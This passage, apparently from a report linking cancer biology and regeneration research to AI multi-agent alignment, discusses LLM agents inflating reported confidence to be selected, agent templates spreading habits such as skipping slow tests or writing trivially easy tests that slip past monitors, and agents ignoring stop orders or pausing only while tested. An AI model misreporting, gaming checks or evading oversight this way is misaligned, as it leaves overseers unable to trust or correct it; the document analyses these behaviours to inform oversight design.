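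Adding a reward for accuracy helped only partly. Zhou and colleagues used a scoring rule that makes honesty the best choice when the score is an agent's only reward. Suppose an agent thinks its answer has a 60% chance of being right but needs to report 70% to be selected. Under a standard rule of this kind, exaggerating lowers its expected score by 0.1² = 0.01 points. If selection is worth more than 0.01 points to the agent, it gains by exaggerating. In the experiment, the rule cut the inflation to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

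Zhou and colleagues then designed payments that cancel what an agent gains from being selected, charge it for displacing others as VCG does, and include a score based on random checks of the answers. They also gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report. The rate of crossing the cutoff fell from 75.3% under the scoring rule alone to 0.8%. A simpler version without the charge had a rate of 2.1% but reproduced the ideal selection more often.

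This experiment is good evidence that well-designed payments can keep AI agents honest. It also shows that the platform has to know everything an agent gains from selection, and that someone has to be able to check the answers. But nobody can check whether an AI system would have settled for a smaller concession than the one it asked for. The payoffs in this experiment also existed only in the models' instructions, so the results show how models respond to stated incentives, not what they would want from a real market.

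Other experiments suggest that the choice of rule matters a lot. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ranked the partners they wanted. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills places by first choices before second choices, agents that misreported their rankings often got partners they preferred, at the expense of others. Few gained this way under a refinement of another method, deferred acceptance. Some misreports may have been mistakes, which the experiment couldn't separate from strategy.

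Agents may also fail to notice that honesty is their best strategy. People have long failed to bid truthfully in sealed second-price auctions. They do better when an open price rises until they drop out, although both formats give the same result to people who play well. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) runs this comparison with language-model agents, holding the rule fixed and changing only how the agents make their choices. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, truthfulness varied between models. A market for AI would therefore need testing on the models that trade in it.

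### Signals that nobody has to report

Stress sharing works best among parts that can't choose what to signal. A part can have a target of its own and still signal accurately, as a thermostat does, because it can't send anything but its true reading. Signals become less reliable when a part can vary them independently of its condition and benefits from the response. This can happen in cells without any intention, since a mutation that turns up the signal may spread if the extra resources help its carriers divide. Lyons and colleagues describe cells as self-interested agents, but their lesson would be safer if cells were simple regulators, because the more literally a part has goals and the means to pursue them, the less its distress signal can be trusted.

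The authors' best answer comes in a follow-up of July 2026, *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, which was also still awaiting peer review. The April preprint says that alignment doesn't depend on matching values, but concludes that it comes from giving people and AI a common goal. The follow-up no longer requires a common goal, which sets it against proposals that do. It argues that parts don't have to know, share or approve of what the whole system does, as long as the signals make whatever relieves a part's own stress also relieve the system's. If agents exaggerate, its remedy is to redesign the signals, as governments do with taxes and subsidies, until exaggerating no longer benefits them.

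Their example of a power grid is the most persuasive. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and each generator responds by producing more. Generators don't have to report the shortage, and none can misstate the frequency, because it is a physical consequence of the shortage. By contrast, energy traders at Enron and other companies were able to manipulate California's electricity market in 2000 and 2001 because markets run on bids, and traders choose what to bid. For the two agents with ten units of compute, the equivalent of frequency would be a measurement, such as how long each agent's jobs wait in the queue. An agent could still submit pointless jobs to lengthen its queue, but these would leave a record that a monitor can inspect.

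*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* also concedes that taking part is "incentivized, not obligatory". Parts can leave, as cells do in cancer, and the paper defers to future work the question of when agents under stress will do so. This gap is pressing for AI because an agent that can get computing power elsewhere can ignore the price.

They also accept that a system of signals may end up serving a goal that no person or organisation has, and they say that what this goal will be is an empirical question. In a market, it depends on who has money. If AI systems came to control much of the spending, their demand for electricity would raise its price, and households would respond by using less. Stress would then pass from the AI systems to people, just as the theory describes.

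## Cancer as cheating and cancer as disconnection

The proposal to align AI through markets leaves open when a part under stress will stop cooperating with the rest. Cancer is the best-studied biological example of this. Many evolutionary biologists see cancer as cheating, which would mean that the designer of an AI collective should find and remove agents that break the rules. Levin sees it as disconnection, which would mean that the designer should reconnect those agents to the group.

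### Breaking a shared rule

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) defines cheating as a breakdown of shared rules that gives the cheater a fitness advantage. A cell's fitness here is how many descendants it leaves compared with other cells. The rules include behaviour that genes encode, such as not dividing when the tissue is full. Aktipis and colleagues don't mean a strategy that evolved for cheating, so a cell whose brake on division broke by accident can be a cheat.

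A cell can meet one of these two conditions without the other. A liver cell that stops making bile but divides no faster than before has broken a rule without gaining from it, and its descendants stay rare. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, describe the reverse in developing fruit flies, where healthier cells routinely outgrow and replace weaker ones. The winners gain descendants but break no rule, because the whole fly benefits. Howe and colleagues call this competition without conflict.

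Aktipis and colleagues list five kinds of cooperation that bodies depend on, which they call the foundations of multicellularity. Tumours cheat on each of them.

| What cells in a body do | What cheating looks like |
|---|---|
| Limit their own division | Uncontrolled growth |
| Die when the body's signals trigger it | Survival of cells that should have died |
| Specialise in different jobs | Unspecialised cells in disorganised masses |
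| Share and transport resources | New blood vessels that feed the tumour |
| Maintain the material between cells | Destruction of that material, which lets the tumour invade |

Aktipis and colleagues found cells cheating on specialisation in every form of multicellular life they surveyed, including plants, fungi and seaweeds. Across more than 9,000 animal post-mortems, cancer appeared in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds. Whales and elephants have less cancer than their huge numbers of cells would suggest, so larger bodies presumably suppress it better.

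In *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers add a sixth foundation, that cells stay close together. This makes it easier for cells to help one another, but they also can't move away from a cheat. So the body has to detect and remove cheats where they are, and Maley and colleagues think this probably drove the evolution of the immune system and other complex defences.

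### A 5% advantage

Suppose a tissue of a million cells renews itself once per generation, and a mutation gives one cell's line 5% more descendants per generation than the other cells have. If p is the line's share of the tissue, the ratio p/(1 − p) grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. After n generations,

p/(1 − p) ≈ 0.000001 × 1.05ⁿ

The line makes up half the tissue when the right side reaches 1, which takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.05), or about 283 generations.

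| Generation | Line's share of the tissue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.013% |
| 200 | 1.7% |
| 283 | 50% |
| 350 | 96% |

If the tissue renews itself every week, the line takes almost five and a half years to make up half of it, and its share stays below 2% for nearly four of those years. The equation includes only a starting share and a rate, with no term for a goal. In the same way, money that earns 5% interest outgrows money that earns none.

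The equation also leaves out luck. If every cell either splits in two or dies, about nine in ten lines with this advantage disappear by chance while they are still small.

A body can stop such a line without catching every cheat. If its defences remove 5% of the line's cells in each generation, the line's size is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 each time, so it slowly shrinks. If they remove 4%, the factor is 1.008, and the line still takes over, but only after more than 1,700 generations. The required removal rate rises with the line's advantage. A line that leaves twice as many descendants as its neighbours reaches half the tissue in 20 generations if unchecked, and the defences have to remove half of it in every generation to hold it steady.

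### Starting again from one cell

Bodies also make cheating less likely to begin or to last. Evolutionary biologists explain this with relatedness, r, which is the chance that two individuals share a gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. A gene that makes its carrier help others can spread if r times the number of descendants the others gain is greater than the number the carrier loses. Suppose a cell gives up one descendant to help another cell gain 1.5. Between full siblings r is 0.5, so the weighted gain is 0.75, which is less than the one descendant lost, and the gene doesn't spread. Between clones r is 1, so the weighted gain is the full 1.5 and the gene spreads.

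Most familiar animals develop from a single cell, so their cells are clones apart from new mutations. This single-cell bottleneck in each generation also separates cheats from cooperators. Suppose 10% of an animal's cells, including 10% of its reproductive cells, carry a cheating mutation. If each offspring grows from one cell, nine in ten have no cheats. The rest consist entirely of cheats and compete poorly with the others. But if the animal reproduces by shedding pieces of 1,000 cells, nearly every piece contains about 100 cheats, which keep multiplying in the next generation.

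A second safeguard is to set aside the germline, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in life. Mutations that arise later in other cells then die with the body. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* gives the example of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which does this after only four rounds of cell division. If an experimenter removes those cells, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm.

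Howe and colleagues show that many animals live without one or both of these safeguards, which biologists often describe as necessary for complex bodies to evolve. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, buds off new individuals every few days and reproduces sexually only occasionally. Some flatworm strains that reproduce only by splitting in two have lived in laboratories for decades and seem to do as well as sexual strains. Many animals, including flatworms, sponges and some starfish, keep cells throughout life that can become either body tissue or eggs and sperm.

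Open conflict among the cells of these animals appears to be rare, though Howe and colleagues caution that researchers have hardly looked for it, and flatworms do get tumours. Even an occasional single-cell stage may be enough to remove cheating cells, and healthier animals outcompete those full of cheats. The evidence suggests that a body can last a long time without a single-cell stage in every generation, if something else limits cheating.

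Policing is one candidate. A honey bee queen mates with many males, so her workers are less closely related than full siblings, and selection might favour workers that lay their own eggs. Other workers quickly remove such eggs. Howe and colleagues compare this to how bodies confine stem cells to particular places and use the immune system to suppress tumours. Cells also have internal checks that make them die or permanently stop dividing if they start to multiply when they shouldn't. Howe and colleagues doubt that policing alone could have produced bodies from loose groups of cells, but it seems to help bodies that already exist.

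They also argue that cancers differ from most cheats because an ordinary tumour dies with its host, so natural selection has only one lifetime to refine it. The exceptions are a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams that spread from one animal to another and show adaptations for avoiding the new host's defences.

### Smaller selves

Lyons and colleagues write that tumour cells have "smaller selves", meaning that cells cut off from their tissue's network also lose the pattern for the whole organ. Healthy cells and tumour cells both look after the thing they belong to, but for a tumour cell that thing is only itself. In *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* (2025), Rosalia Moreddu, an engineer at the University of Southampton, and Levin call cancer a dissociative identity disorder of the cells' collective intelligence.

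The claim is easier to test when stated without reference to selves. If a tumour results from lost contact, restoring the electrical state of healthy tissue should make at least some tumours disappear, even though their cells still carry the mutation that started them. Levin's laboratory has tested this in frog tadpoles.

### Tumours in tadpoles

The inside of a resting cell is electrically negative compared with the outside. Tumour cells tend to be depolarised, meaning their insides are less negative than those of healthy cells. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression*, a 2022 review, gives a voltage of −60 millivolts for healthy human breast cells and −13 for breast cancer cells from patients. Hyperpolarisation makes a cell's inside more negative.

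In *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, Chernet and Levin (2013) gave frog embryos oncogenes, which are genes that can cause cancer, and found that the resulting tumour-like growths were depolarised. According to Medical Xpress (2013), they also gave some embryos an extra chloride or potassium channel that hyperpolarises cells, and each type of channel led to substantially fewer tumours. In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, Chernet and Levin (2014) report that hyperpolarising cells far from the oncogene also reduced the number of tumours.

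Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, used light to control when the voltage changed. They injected one cell of each 16-cell frog embryo with RNA for a tumour-causing mutant form of the human gene KRAS. The same cell received RNA for one of two proteins that hyperpolarise frog embryo cells under light. One protein pumps protons out of the cell, and the other is a channel that lets positive ions leak out.

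Some embryos then spent 24 hours under pulses of light, starting four hours after the injection, while others received the same RNA but no light. Under light, 32% fewer embryos with the pump developed tumours, and 31% fewer with the channel did. In another test, Chernet and colleagues switched on the light only after tumours had formed. The tumours disappeared in 31% more embryos with light than without, and two muscle genes that had been overactive in tadpoles with tumours returned to normal levels. The cells in all these tests had received the KRAS mutation.

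Two proteins that move ions in different ways had nearly the same effect, so the voltage is a more likely cause than any particular ion. Chernet and colleagues report, without showing the data, that light made no difference to embryos that had received only KRAS. They tried three cancer drugs in the same test and found no benefit, but concede that a different treatment schedule might have worked.

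Even so, these results in tadpoles may not apply to human patients. The growths have many features of human tumours, such as rapid division and new blood vessels, but they appear in embryos that are still forming their organs. The channel hyperpolarises frog embryos because they live in water with very little salt, so positive ions flow out of their cells. In mammalian neurons, which are surrounded by salty fluid, the same kind of channel has the opposite effect.

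All of these tadpole experiments come from Levin's laboratory, so an independent replication would add more confidence than another variation from the same lab. Evidence from other researchers and other systems gives the general idea some support. A May 2026 review, *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?*, concludes that disturbed voltage is often a result of cancer-causing signals and, in certain contexts, also a cause of malignant behaviour.

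### When fewer connections meant fewer tumours

Besides voltage, the disconnection account relies on gap junctions, through which cells are supposed to belong to the larger network. Here the tadpole results are awkward for Levin's account. In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) first checked whether the tumours had lost contact. They injected the cell that received KRAS with a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions and another that was too large. In all five embryos they tested, the small dye spread from the tumour into healthy tissue, which showed that the tumours were still connected.

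Next they blocked the junctions in different parts of the embryo, using an altered junction protein.

| Treatment of embryos with KRAS on one side | Embryos with tumours |
|---|---|
| Junctions left alone | 35% |
| Junctions blocked on the tumour's side | About 28% |
| Junctions blocked on the opposite side | About 19% |
| Junctions blocked on both sides | About 29% |

Blocking junctions reduced the number of tumours in every location tested. Adding permanently open junctions, either away from the oncogene or throughout the embryo, raised the share of embryos with tumours by 6.4 to 11.4 percentage points.

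Chernet, Fields and Levin write that these results surprised them. Many human tumours have fewer junctions than healthy tissue, and in one study, mice that lacked a junction protein developed liver tumours 25 times as often as usual. But other cancers use connections. Melanoma cells, for example, have few junctions of a certain type while they stay in the skin and more after they leave, which may help them attach to blood vessels. Chernet, Fields and Levin suggest treatments that would isolate tumour cells from their neighbours rather than reconnect them.

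They explain the results with a model that does not mention goals. Each side of the embryo sends the other a signal that slows cell division. Cells with blocked junctions can't detect the incoming signal, so they compensate by sending 50% more of their own. A tumour on the other side therefore receives 50% more of the signal. Under the model's assumption that this makes tumours 50% less likely, the predicted share is 17.5%, close to the observed share of about 19%.

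They built these assumptions around results they already had, so the close match is weak evidence. A new prediction gives better evidence. The model's signal runs between left and right, so blocking junctions between the embryo's back and belly should matter much less. When they tried this, 32.4% of embryos had tumours, almost the same as without blocking. When they blocked junctions on the side opposite the tumour, 20.5% did. They haven't identified the signal, but one candidate is butyrate, a small molecule that suppresses tumours and affects enzymes that help control which genes are active. In their earlier experiments, its transport into cells depended on voltage.

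We can therefore replace the claim about smaller selves with the claim that tumours grow where cells receive too little of a signal that limits growth, or no longer respond to it. This accounts for the light experiments and the effects of distant cells. It also fits the junction results, because a junction can carry signals that limit growth or signals that promote it, and blocking it may alter what cells send elsewhere. The original claim fits those results less well, because if connections enlarge a cell's self, blocking them should have produced more tumours. A defender could say that only the right pattern of connections enlarges the self, but then predicting tumours would require knowing what each connection carries, and the size of the self would add nothing.

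Cancer cells are also less isolated than "disconnection" suggests. Maley and colleagues report that they can divide up work, and that clusters of them spread better than single cells. Moreddu and Levin partly allow for this by describing a tumour as its cells' attempt to become multicellular again.

A tumour can involve both cheating and disconnection. A mutation that makes a cell ignore a growth-limiting signal disconnects it in one sense, and if the cell then leaves more descendants, it is also a cheat. The difference matters in practice once someone restores the signal. Suppose one tumour cell in a million can't respond to it, and the restored signal makes the other cells leave half as many descendants per generation as that one. That cell's descendants will make up about half the tumour after 20 generations. Chernet and colleagues scored their animals as young tadpoles, too early to show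 whether tumours would return in this way.

### Can copies of one model cheat?

Cheating in this sense requires that the members of a group vary, that they pass on their differences, and that some differences lead to more copies than others.

*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, a 2023 review, explains that the cells of a body start out with no potential for conflict because they are clones, but that mutations gradually create it as the cells divide. Copies of one AI model look safe at first because copying a model doesn't normally change its weights, the numbers that it learns in training.

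But identical weights don't guarantee cooperation. Clonal cells cooperate because genes that made clones help one another left more copies of themselves over many generations. Copies of a language model have no such history. For example, two copies of a trading program will bid against each other if different clients run them.

Agents with identical weights can also differ in their instructions, notes and tools. Some variation is harmless here because the next copy does not inherit it. When copies of GPT-4o gave different answers to the same difficult question, for example, most of the difference presumably came from the randomness in how a language model picks its words. Differences become heritable when an agent leaves notes for its successor, writes instructions for agents it starts, or has its set-up saved as a template. These differences are under selection if the platform gives more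 work to some templates than to others.

Suppose a platform runs 30,000 agents, as Anthropic's most-used internal platform did in August 2026, and reuses the templates of agents that finish quickly. One agent writes a note that skipping the slow tests saves time, and its template gets 5% more copies per round than the others. By the same equation, the template takes about 211 rounds to spread from one agent to half of them, or about nine days at one round an hour. The agent may have written the note only to record what worked, without wanting it to spread.

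Stated without goal words, the lesson is that any habit copied along with success will spread, whether or not it serves the group. This depends on the three conditions, not on cells having goals, so it applies to AI on any platform that creates those conditions. A company can remove one of the conditions, using the three biological safeguards as models.

To imitate the bottleneck, a company could regularly restart every agent from one reviewed template and clear its notes. This would erase useful experience along with bad habits, and any mistake in the template would reach every agent. Some flatworms survive without regular bottlenecks, but they live in large populations in which unhealthy worms die out. A company with a single large collective has no equivalent, but it could run several separate collectives and shut down the worst, provided that it judges them by something other than speed.

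The germline suggests another precaution, this one about training data. Howe and colleagues describe a group of human disorders that become more common with the father's age, and faster than the mutation rate alone would explain. Certain mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm divide more often, so they end up in a disproportionate number of sperm and then disrupt development in the child. AI companies could create a similar problem by training new models on text that their working agents produce. The agents that write the most would have the most influence on the next model, whether or not their habits were good. Reviewing that text, or leaving it out, would give some of the protection that an early germline gives.

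An ordinary tumour dies with its host, which limits its spread. Shared memory weakens this protection in groups of AI agents, because a bad instruction in shared notes can outlast every agent that was running when it appeared, and later agents may copy and refine it. Such an instruction resembles the rare cancers that spread between animals. A company that only shut down the misbehaving agents would leave the instruction in place.

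A monitor that removes rule-breakers corresponds to policing, and the catch rate it needs depends on how fast the behaviour spreads. If a bad template doubles its share every hour, catching 5% of its copies an hour will barely slow it. Policing also influences which cheats survive. Howe and colleagues expect tumours to arise where the body's defences are weakest. Similarly, if a monitor reliably catches agents that delete tests but not agents that write tests so easy that almost any code passes, the second habit is likely to become the more common one. This can happen without any agent planning to evade the monitor.

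### Reconnecting agents that still respond

Reconnecting a part works only if it can still respond, as some AI agents clearly can. A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task may lose its original instructions when software shortens the record of its work to make room. If it then starts changing files it was told to leave alone, resending the instructions may be enough to correct it. Removing the agent would waste its work, and its replacement could fail in the same way.

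Some agents receive a message to stop and keep working anyway. Maley and colleagues report that healthy cells stop dividing when food is short, whereas cancer cells often respond only partly or not at all. Doctors might be able to use this difference, because chemotherapy that attacks dividing cells does less harm to healthy cells during a fast. A similar test for AI would send all agents a routine order to pause and check which ones keep working. It would find only agents that openly ignore the order, because a capable agent could pause during the test and resume afterwards.

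The light experiments also offer a lesson about how to restore a connection. The researchers put the light-sensitive protein into the cells along with the oncogene, before there was any tumour. Switching on the light changed the cells' voltage directly, whereas a message to an AI agent works only if the agent acts on it. The closer equivalent is for an operator to edit the agent's stored instructions or restart it from an earlier state, and the operator needs to have arranged this access before anything goes wrong. The protein also had to be in the tumour cells themselves to work, so a control that only well-behaved agents carry would not be enough.

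More connections meant more tumours in the junction experiments, which is a reason for caution. If an agent has picked up a false belief or a malicious instruction, reconnecting it to shared memory may spread the problem to agents that were fine. It would be safer to isolate the agent first, correct its instructions, and give it a few test tasks. If it returns to normal, it can rejoin the group. Otherwise, the operator should treat it as a cheat and remove it, along with any notes it left.

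This depends on knowing why the agent went wrong, but not on whether it has a small or large self. From outside, an agent that lacks an instruction can look the same as one that ignores it.

### Can machines get cancer?

Moreddu and Levin argue that today's robots and computers can't get anything like cancer, because their intelligence exists at only one level and rests on "passive parts with no significant agendas of their own". They regard this as a limitation. In their view, each part of a living body has abilities of its own, which makes the parts unreliable but also makes bodies so adaptable.

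The claim fails if cancer is cheating, because cheating requires copying, variation and selection but no agenda. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra and started it with an 80-instruction program that copied itself. He introduced random errors, and the copies competed for memory and processor time. A 45-instruction program soon appeared that had lost the code for copying itself and used its neighbours' code instead. Tierra's programs were not parts of a body, so this was parasitism and not quite cancer. But it shows that passive lines of code can exploit one another without agendas.

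The claim is more plausible for an ordinary computer, whose parts don't copy themselves or compete to do so. A memory chip that fails is just broken. Moreddu and Levin may therefore be right that most machines don't get cancer but wrong about why.

Even on Moreddu and Levin's own reasoning, the claim gives no reassurance about AI collectives. An AI agent has a task, chooses how to complete it, and can start other agents, so a collective is not made of passive parts. Levin also takes a broad view of what counts as an agent in *Mind Everywhere*, where he and Resnik include computer programs. Moreddu and Levin's argument therefore has to depend on the word "significant", and they don't say how significant an agenda has to be.

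Moreddu and Levin also disagree with Howe and colleagues about how clever tumours are. Tumours can change the behaviour of nearby healthy cells, for example by making them release growth factors. Moreddu and Levin think this is unlikely to be a specific adaptation, because evolution has favoured bodies that resist cancer, not clever tumours. They conclude that it is a form of intelligence. Howe and colleagues also think that selection has too little time to produce complex adaptations in a tumour, but they conclude that there is "no cleverness" in how cancers arise and evolve. Their conclusion needs fewer assumptions. Tumour cells inherit their host's whole genome, including genes that healthy cells use to attract blood vessels and repair wounds. A mutation that switches on these genes at the wrong time can produce elaborate behaviour that did not have to evolve within the tumour.

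Moreddu and Levin want engineers to borrow from cancer. In their proposals, devices short of computing power would take spare capacity from their neighbours, as tumours draw on nearby blood vessels. Sensor networks would spread tasks to surviving nodes when a server fails, as tumours spread through a body, and security software would disguise itself as harmless processes. They acknowledge that such systems might drain their neighbours, multiply tasks out of control or help attackers, and suggest checkpoints that erase harmful changes.

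Engineers already build useful networks that move work away from broken servers. The risk rises sharply if the nodes also copy their settings to other nodes and the settings that take the most capacity spread fastest, because the network then meets all three conditions for cheating. A designer can keep the rerouting and prevent this spread by having nodes request capacity from a scheduler they can't modify, and by installing new settings only from a central, reviewed copy.

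## Two-headed flatworms and the rewriting of a collective's target

Isolating, restarting or removing agents changes the members of a group. Flatworm experiments from Levin's laboratory suggest that one could instead change the pattern the members build towards and leave the members alone. Levin explains the appeal in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* by comparing a clock with a simple self-regulating circuit. Someone who wants to redirect the circuit only needs to know how to read and write its setpoint, whereas changing what the clock does means rewiring it, which takes detailed knowledge of the mechanism.

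### Three days in octanol

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. A trunk with both ends cut off normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, cut trunks from genetically identical worms and kept them for three days in water containing octanol, which blocks gap junctions. Octanol washes out of the tissue within about a day. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of the 593 trunks had a head at each end and 72% looked normal. The other 3% or so had grown into eyeless shapes.

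When Durant and colleagues cut the normal-looking treated worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, 23% grew two heads. Untreated trunks of this size don't do that, which suggests that the drug had affected these worms, though most biologists would assume it hadn't.

| Worms that were cut | Liquid they regrew in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never treated before | Octanol | 25% of 593 grew two heads |
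| Two-headed | Plain water | 100% of 100 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Plain water | 23% of 155 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% of 439 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Drug that makes cells more negative inside | 34% of 102 grew one head |
| Normal-looking after octanol | The same drug | 1% of 100 grew two heads |

The two-headed worms kept regrowing two heads for months, until they were too small to cut. They also did so after splitting in two on their own, which is how these worms usually reproduce.

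When the normal-looking worms were cut repeatedly, the share growing two heads stayed about the same over several rounds. If only a few of them had been committed to growing two heads and the rest were unaffected, repeated cutting would have used up the committed ones and the share would have fallen. Durant and colleagues conclude that the treatment had changed all of these worms, and call them "cryptic" because the change only appears after a cut. They also found that two neighbouring pieces of one treated trunk could end up with different body plans, so chance seems to operate separately in each piece.

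### What was different about the normal-looking worms

Durant and colleagues looked for the hidden change in the cryptic worms' gene activity and stem cells. Genes that mark head tissue were active only at the front, a gene that marks tails was active at the back as usual, and dividing stem cells were in their normal positions. These checks covered a handful of genes in small groups of worms, and the researchers acknowledge that some untested gene might differ.

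Membrane voltage did differ between cryptic and ordinary worms. A voltage-sensitive dye showed that an ordinary worm's head end is depolarised, or less negative inside the cells, compared with its tail. The cryptic worms were also depolarised at the tail, so their tails were electrically more like heads. The dye shows only relative differences, and only in the outermost few layers of cells. The comparison focused on cryptic worms that later grew two heads, so it can't show whether those that later grew one head had the same voltage pattern.

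If the voltage pattern controls what grows, changing it should change the outcome. Researchers can't yet add chosen ion channels to planarians, as they can with frogs, so Durant and colleagues used a drug that blocks a pump exchanging protons for potassium, which makes planarian tissue more negative inside. About a third of the treated two-headed worms regrew with one head. Because the drug was already known to suppress head growth, the stronger evidence is that these worms stayed single-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting, which the drug's immediate effect cannot explain. They had also become fully normal, and not cryptic.

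### A rewritten memory or a missing one

Durant and colleagues call the voltage pattern a "pattern memory". They interpret it as an electrical record of the anatomy the worm will build after an injury, separate from its present anatomy. An earlier review, *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, makes the broader claim that many tissues can record past events in lasting changes to their electrical circuits.

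Their own model of the results is more modest. In it, a signal travelling from head to tail keeps steering injured worms towards the normal body. Octanol interrupts the signal, and the depolarised tail then prevents it from restarting. At the next cut, the processes that build heads and tails compete, and chance determines the outcome. On this model, a cryptic worm has lost the signal that ruled out a second head, but it has no plan for one.

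The effect of a second dose of octanol supports this version. If cryptic worms were partway towards two heads, the second dose should have raised the share that grew two heads, but that share barely changed. So "rewriting the target" describes the two-headed worms better than the cryptic ones, whose target seems to have been partly erased.

### The chemical account of heads and tails

Other laboratories explain the choice between head and tail through chemical signals. *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* (Miliard, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) summarises this account. Any wound switches on a gene called *wnt1*, which promotes tails. A wound that faces forwards also strongly switches on *notum*, whose protein blocks the Wnt signal, and a head grows there. Both genes respond within about six hours.

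Interfering with the chemistry can produce two-headed worms without octanol. Suppressing *β-catenin-1*, a gene that the Wnt signal acts through, makes worms grow heads where tails should be, and even uncut worms grow heads around their edges. Cloutier, McMann and colleagues (2021), in *activin-2 is required for regeneration of polarity on the planarian anterior-posterior axis*, got heads on rear-facing wounds by suppressing a different signalling gene.

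The chemical account has gaps too. The tissue must already have a direction for a wound to respond differently depending on which way it faces. Miliard and colleagues think that muscle fibres running the length of the body may provide that direction. When they suppressed a gene called *egal-1*, most worms switched on *notum* at both ends, yet still regrew heads and tails in the right places. They write that the core mechanism "remains unresolved".

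Levin's own laboratory has proposed an account that relies heavily on chemistry. In *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (2019), Pietak, Bischof and colleagues propose that nerves carry signalling molecules along the body, and that the direction most nerves run determines which end becomes the head. Two-headed worms have nerves running in both directions, which could explain why they keep their form, without invoking electrical memory. The trunks that Durant and colleagues recut included the middle of the worm, where the two halves meet, so their anatomy was already symmetrical. A piece taken entirely from one half should have nerves that mostly run one way, and should be more likely to grow into an ordinary worm. Pietak and colleagues cut two-headed worms in several such ways, and report that their model accurately predicted the results of new cuts.

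The cryptic worms are harder to explain this way because their anatomy looks normal. Other evidence also supports an electrical role. The review *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that opening chloride channels in a solution that depolarises the cells also produces two heads. The Tufts University thesis *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm* argues that electrical signals affect polarity before the first known difference in gene activity between the two wounds.

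*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* explains that octanol disturbs both the electrical signals and the small molecules that pass between cells. Experiments with octanol therefore can't show which of the two causes the change in anatomy. Most likely, voltage and chemistry affect each other, and a lasting change in one can sustain a change in the other. Either way, something other than the DNA sequence persists in the tissue and influences what grows next.

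### How a switch can remember

A very simple system can keep a record of a past event without having a goal. Take one cell from the two-cell model, without its neighbour, and add a push I from outside:

V′ = V − V³ + I

With no push, the cell rests at either −1 or +1. If it starts at −1, a constant push of 0.3 moves it to about −0.79, where its pull back towards −1 cancels the push. When the push stops, the cell returns to −1, however long the push lasted.

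The cell's pull towards −1 never exceeds about 0.385, so a push of 0.5 overcomes it everywhere. How long the push lasts now matters, because V takes about five units of time to reach zero.

| Push | How long it lasts | V when the push stops | Where V settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Any length of time | −0.79 at most | −1 |
| 0.5 | 4 units | about −0.3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 6 units | about 0.8 | +1 |

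In the last case, the cell stays at +1 after the push ends. Returning it to −1 takes a push the other way that is also strong enough and long enough. The cell's state is now a memory of the first push, in the same sense that a light switch left on is a memory of someone flipping it, but the equation contains no target and no comparison.

This resembles the two-headed worms, which take one treatment to produce and an opposite one to change some of them back. The cryptic worms need a further explanation, since they are stable until someone cuts them and then can grow back with either one head or two. A system with a third resting state could behave like this without needing a goal.

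### What would show that the worm stores a target

A switch can be part of a control system, as in thermostats with day and night settings, where the heater works towards whichever temperature is selected. So the evidence has to show that some part of the worm holds the target, and that other parts compare the body with that target and correct the difference.

The cryptic worms are evidence both for and against this. Their outward anatomy is normal but their response to injury has changed, so the stored state is at least partly separate from the body it affects. But a thermostat turned up to 22 degrees heats a 20-degree room without any further disturbance, whereas an uncut cryptic worm keeps its tail for weeks. Perhaps the body is compared with the stored state only at wounds. If so, the reason isn't that uncut worms can't grow extra heads, since they do when experimenters suppress *β-catenin-1*.

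A better test would be to measure the tail voltage of a large group of cryptic worms, cut all of them, and check whether the voltage predicted which ones grew two heads. If the voltage only sets the odds, a group with more strongly depolarised tails should produce two-headed worms more often. Either result would connect a measurable state to a later outcome, which is what critics of biological agency ask for.

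Evidence that the stored pattern can take many values, like the setting on a thermostat dial, would be more convincing still. For example, researchers might write a voltage pattern for a head on the worm's left side, or for a tail twice the usual length, and find that the worm builds it. If the available outcomes remain a short list such as no head, one head and two heads, a system with several attractors explains them just as well. Levin and Resnik argue that biological systems store and use information related to goals, but the simpler account is enough to explain the flatworm results so far.

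### Artificial cells with and without a dial

The difference is easier to see in programs, because programmers know where everything is stored. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, including Levin, trained a grid of identical artificial cells to grow a small picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers, which record its colour, its opacity and some signals without a fixed meaning. At each step, every cell uses the same small neural network, with about 8,000 adjustable values, to update its numbers based on its own state and that of its immediate neighbours.

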